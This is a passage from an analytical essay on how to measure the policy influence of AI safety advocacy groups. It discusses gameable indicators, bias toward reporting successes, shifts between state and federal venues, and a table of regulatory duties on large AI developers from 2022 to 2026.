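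An indicator can also become less informative as the tactic it measures becomes common. A Stanford Social Innovation Review essay on evaluating advocacy gives the example of flooding Congress with phone calls, which used to show mass support but became nearly useless when everyone did it. If congressional staff now hear from many AI groups every month, a meeting in 2026 may be weaker evidence of influence than one in 2022.

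The essay recommends that funders judge organisations over many years by how well they adapt, rather than campaign by campaign. This makes it harder to game a single number, but it relies heavily on the judgment of evaluators, who may favour people they know. Funders could also ask a random sample of congressional staff, in confidence, which groups had been useful. A group can't easily improve its result in such a survey by sending more emails.

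Success stories are a related problem because groups have more reason to record their wins than their failures. Suppose advocates run 40 campaigns and win four (these figures are also invented). If they publish accounts of all four wins but only six of the 36 failures, their success rate appears to be 40% instead of 10%. If three groups each write up every win as their own, there are 12 accounts of success and six of failure, and the rate appears to be 67%.

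According to the review's essay, most advocacy efforts fail to achieve even modest goals, and many groups claim to have been decisive whenever a law passes. The essay compares the American health reform of 2010 with the climate bill that never reached the Senate floor. Both had enormous, well-funded campaigns, and the essay suggests that luck may have decided which one succeeded. People who studied only the health campaign would probably have drawn confident lessons from methods that the climate campaign also used.

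This bias can create a false trend. There are more AI safety groups than in 2022, with more staff to write annual reports, so the number of published successes would probably have grown even if the groups had not become more influential. Groups could reduce the bias by registering each campaign's aim before it starts, as medical researchers do with trials, and reporting the result either way. An outside researcher can partly correct for it by starting with a list of bills introduced and finding out what happened to each.

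### When the venue changes

Advocates who lose access to the White House may take the same proposals to state governments. Suppose a group has eight staff working on the White House and two on state governments, and reverses those numbers after an election. Its federal activity falls by 75% and its state activity quadruples, so tracking only one of them would suggest a large change in the group's overall activity, even though it still has ten staff.

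The Stanford Social Innovation Review essay argues that American government sets its agenda in many places at once, and that advocates can't know in advance which will be open. Much of their effort will therefore look wasted, so evaluators should judge their efforts as a whole. A researcher comparing 2022 with 2026 should fix the list of venues at the start, or the analysis will tend to favor the venues where advocates are doing best.

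Legislative calendars affect comparisons between years. Brennen reports that 39 states had enacted AI laws by July in 2025, but only 29 had by July in 2026, and suggests that federal pressure may have discouraged some of them. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular legislative sessions only in odd-numbered years, so their schedules may account for up to four states in that drop of ten. Comparing 2025 with 2023, or 2026 with 2024, avoids most of this problem.

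It is also hard to say how many state laws equal one federal rule. A count of laws would treat California and New York as two wins, although both require the same few companies to publish much the same documents. An alternative is to list the duties that matter to advocates and record whether any American government imposes them on the largest developers:

| Duty | End of 2022 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | December 2026 |
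|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report safety tests to the federal government | No | Yes, under Biden's order | No | No, only voluntary testing |
| Publish a safety framework | No | No | Not yet (California's law signed) | Yes, in California |
| Report serious incidents to a state | No | No | Not yet (California's law signed) | Yes, in California |
| Arrange yearly outside audits | No | No | No | Not yet (Illinois's law signed) |

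This approach works across governments because it starts from what companies must do. It doesn't show how strict each duty is, who enforces it or whether advocates were responsible for it. New York's law would add little to the table when it takes effect in January, but it would give companies a second regulator and keep the duties in force if California repealed its law.

The table would also work better than a count of state laws if AI legislation moved to Congress. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a federal framework that would override state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". If such a law replaced California's duties with equivalent federal ones, the entries would stay "yes"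 and only the venue would change. If it suspended those duties without replacing them, the entries would become "no", even though Congress had passed a law on the advocates' issue.
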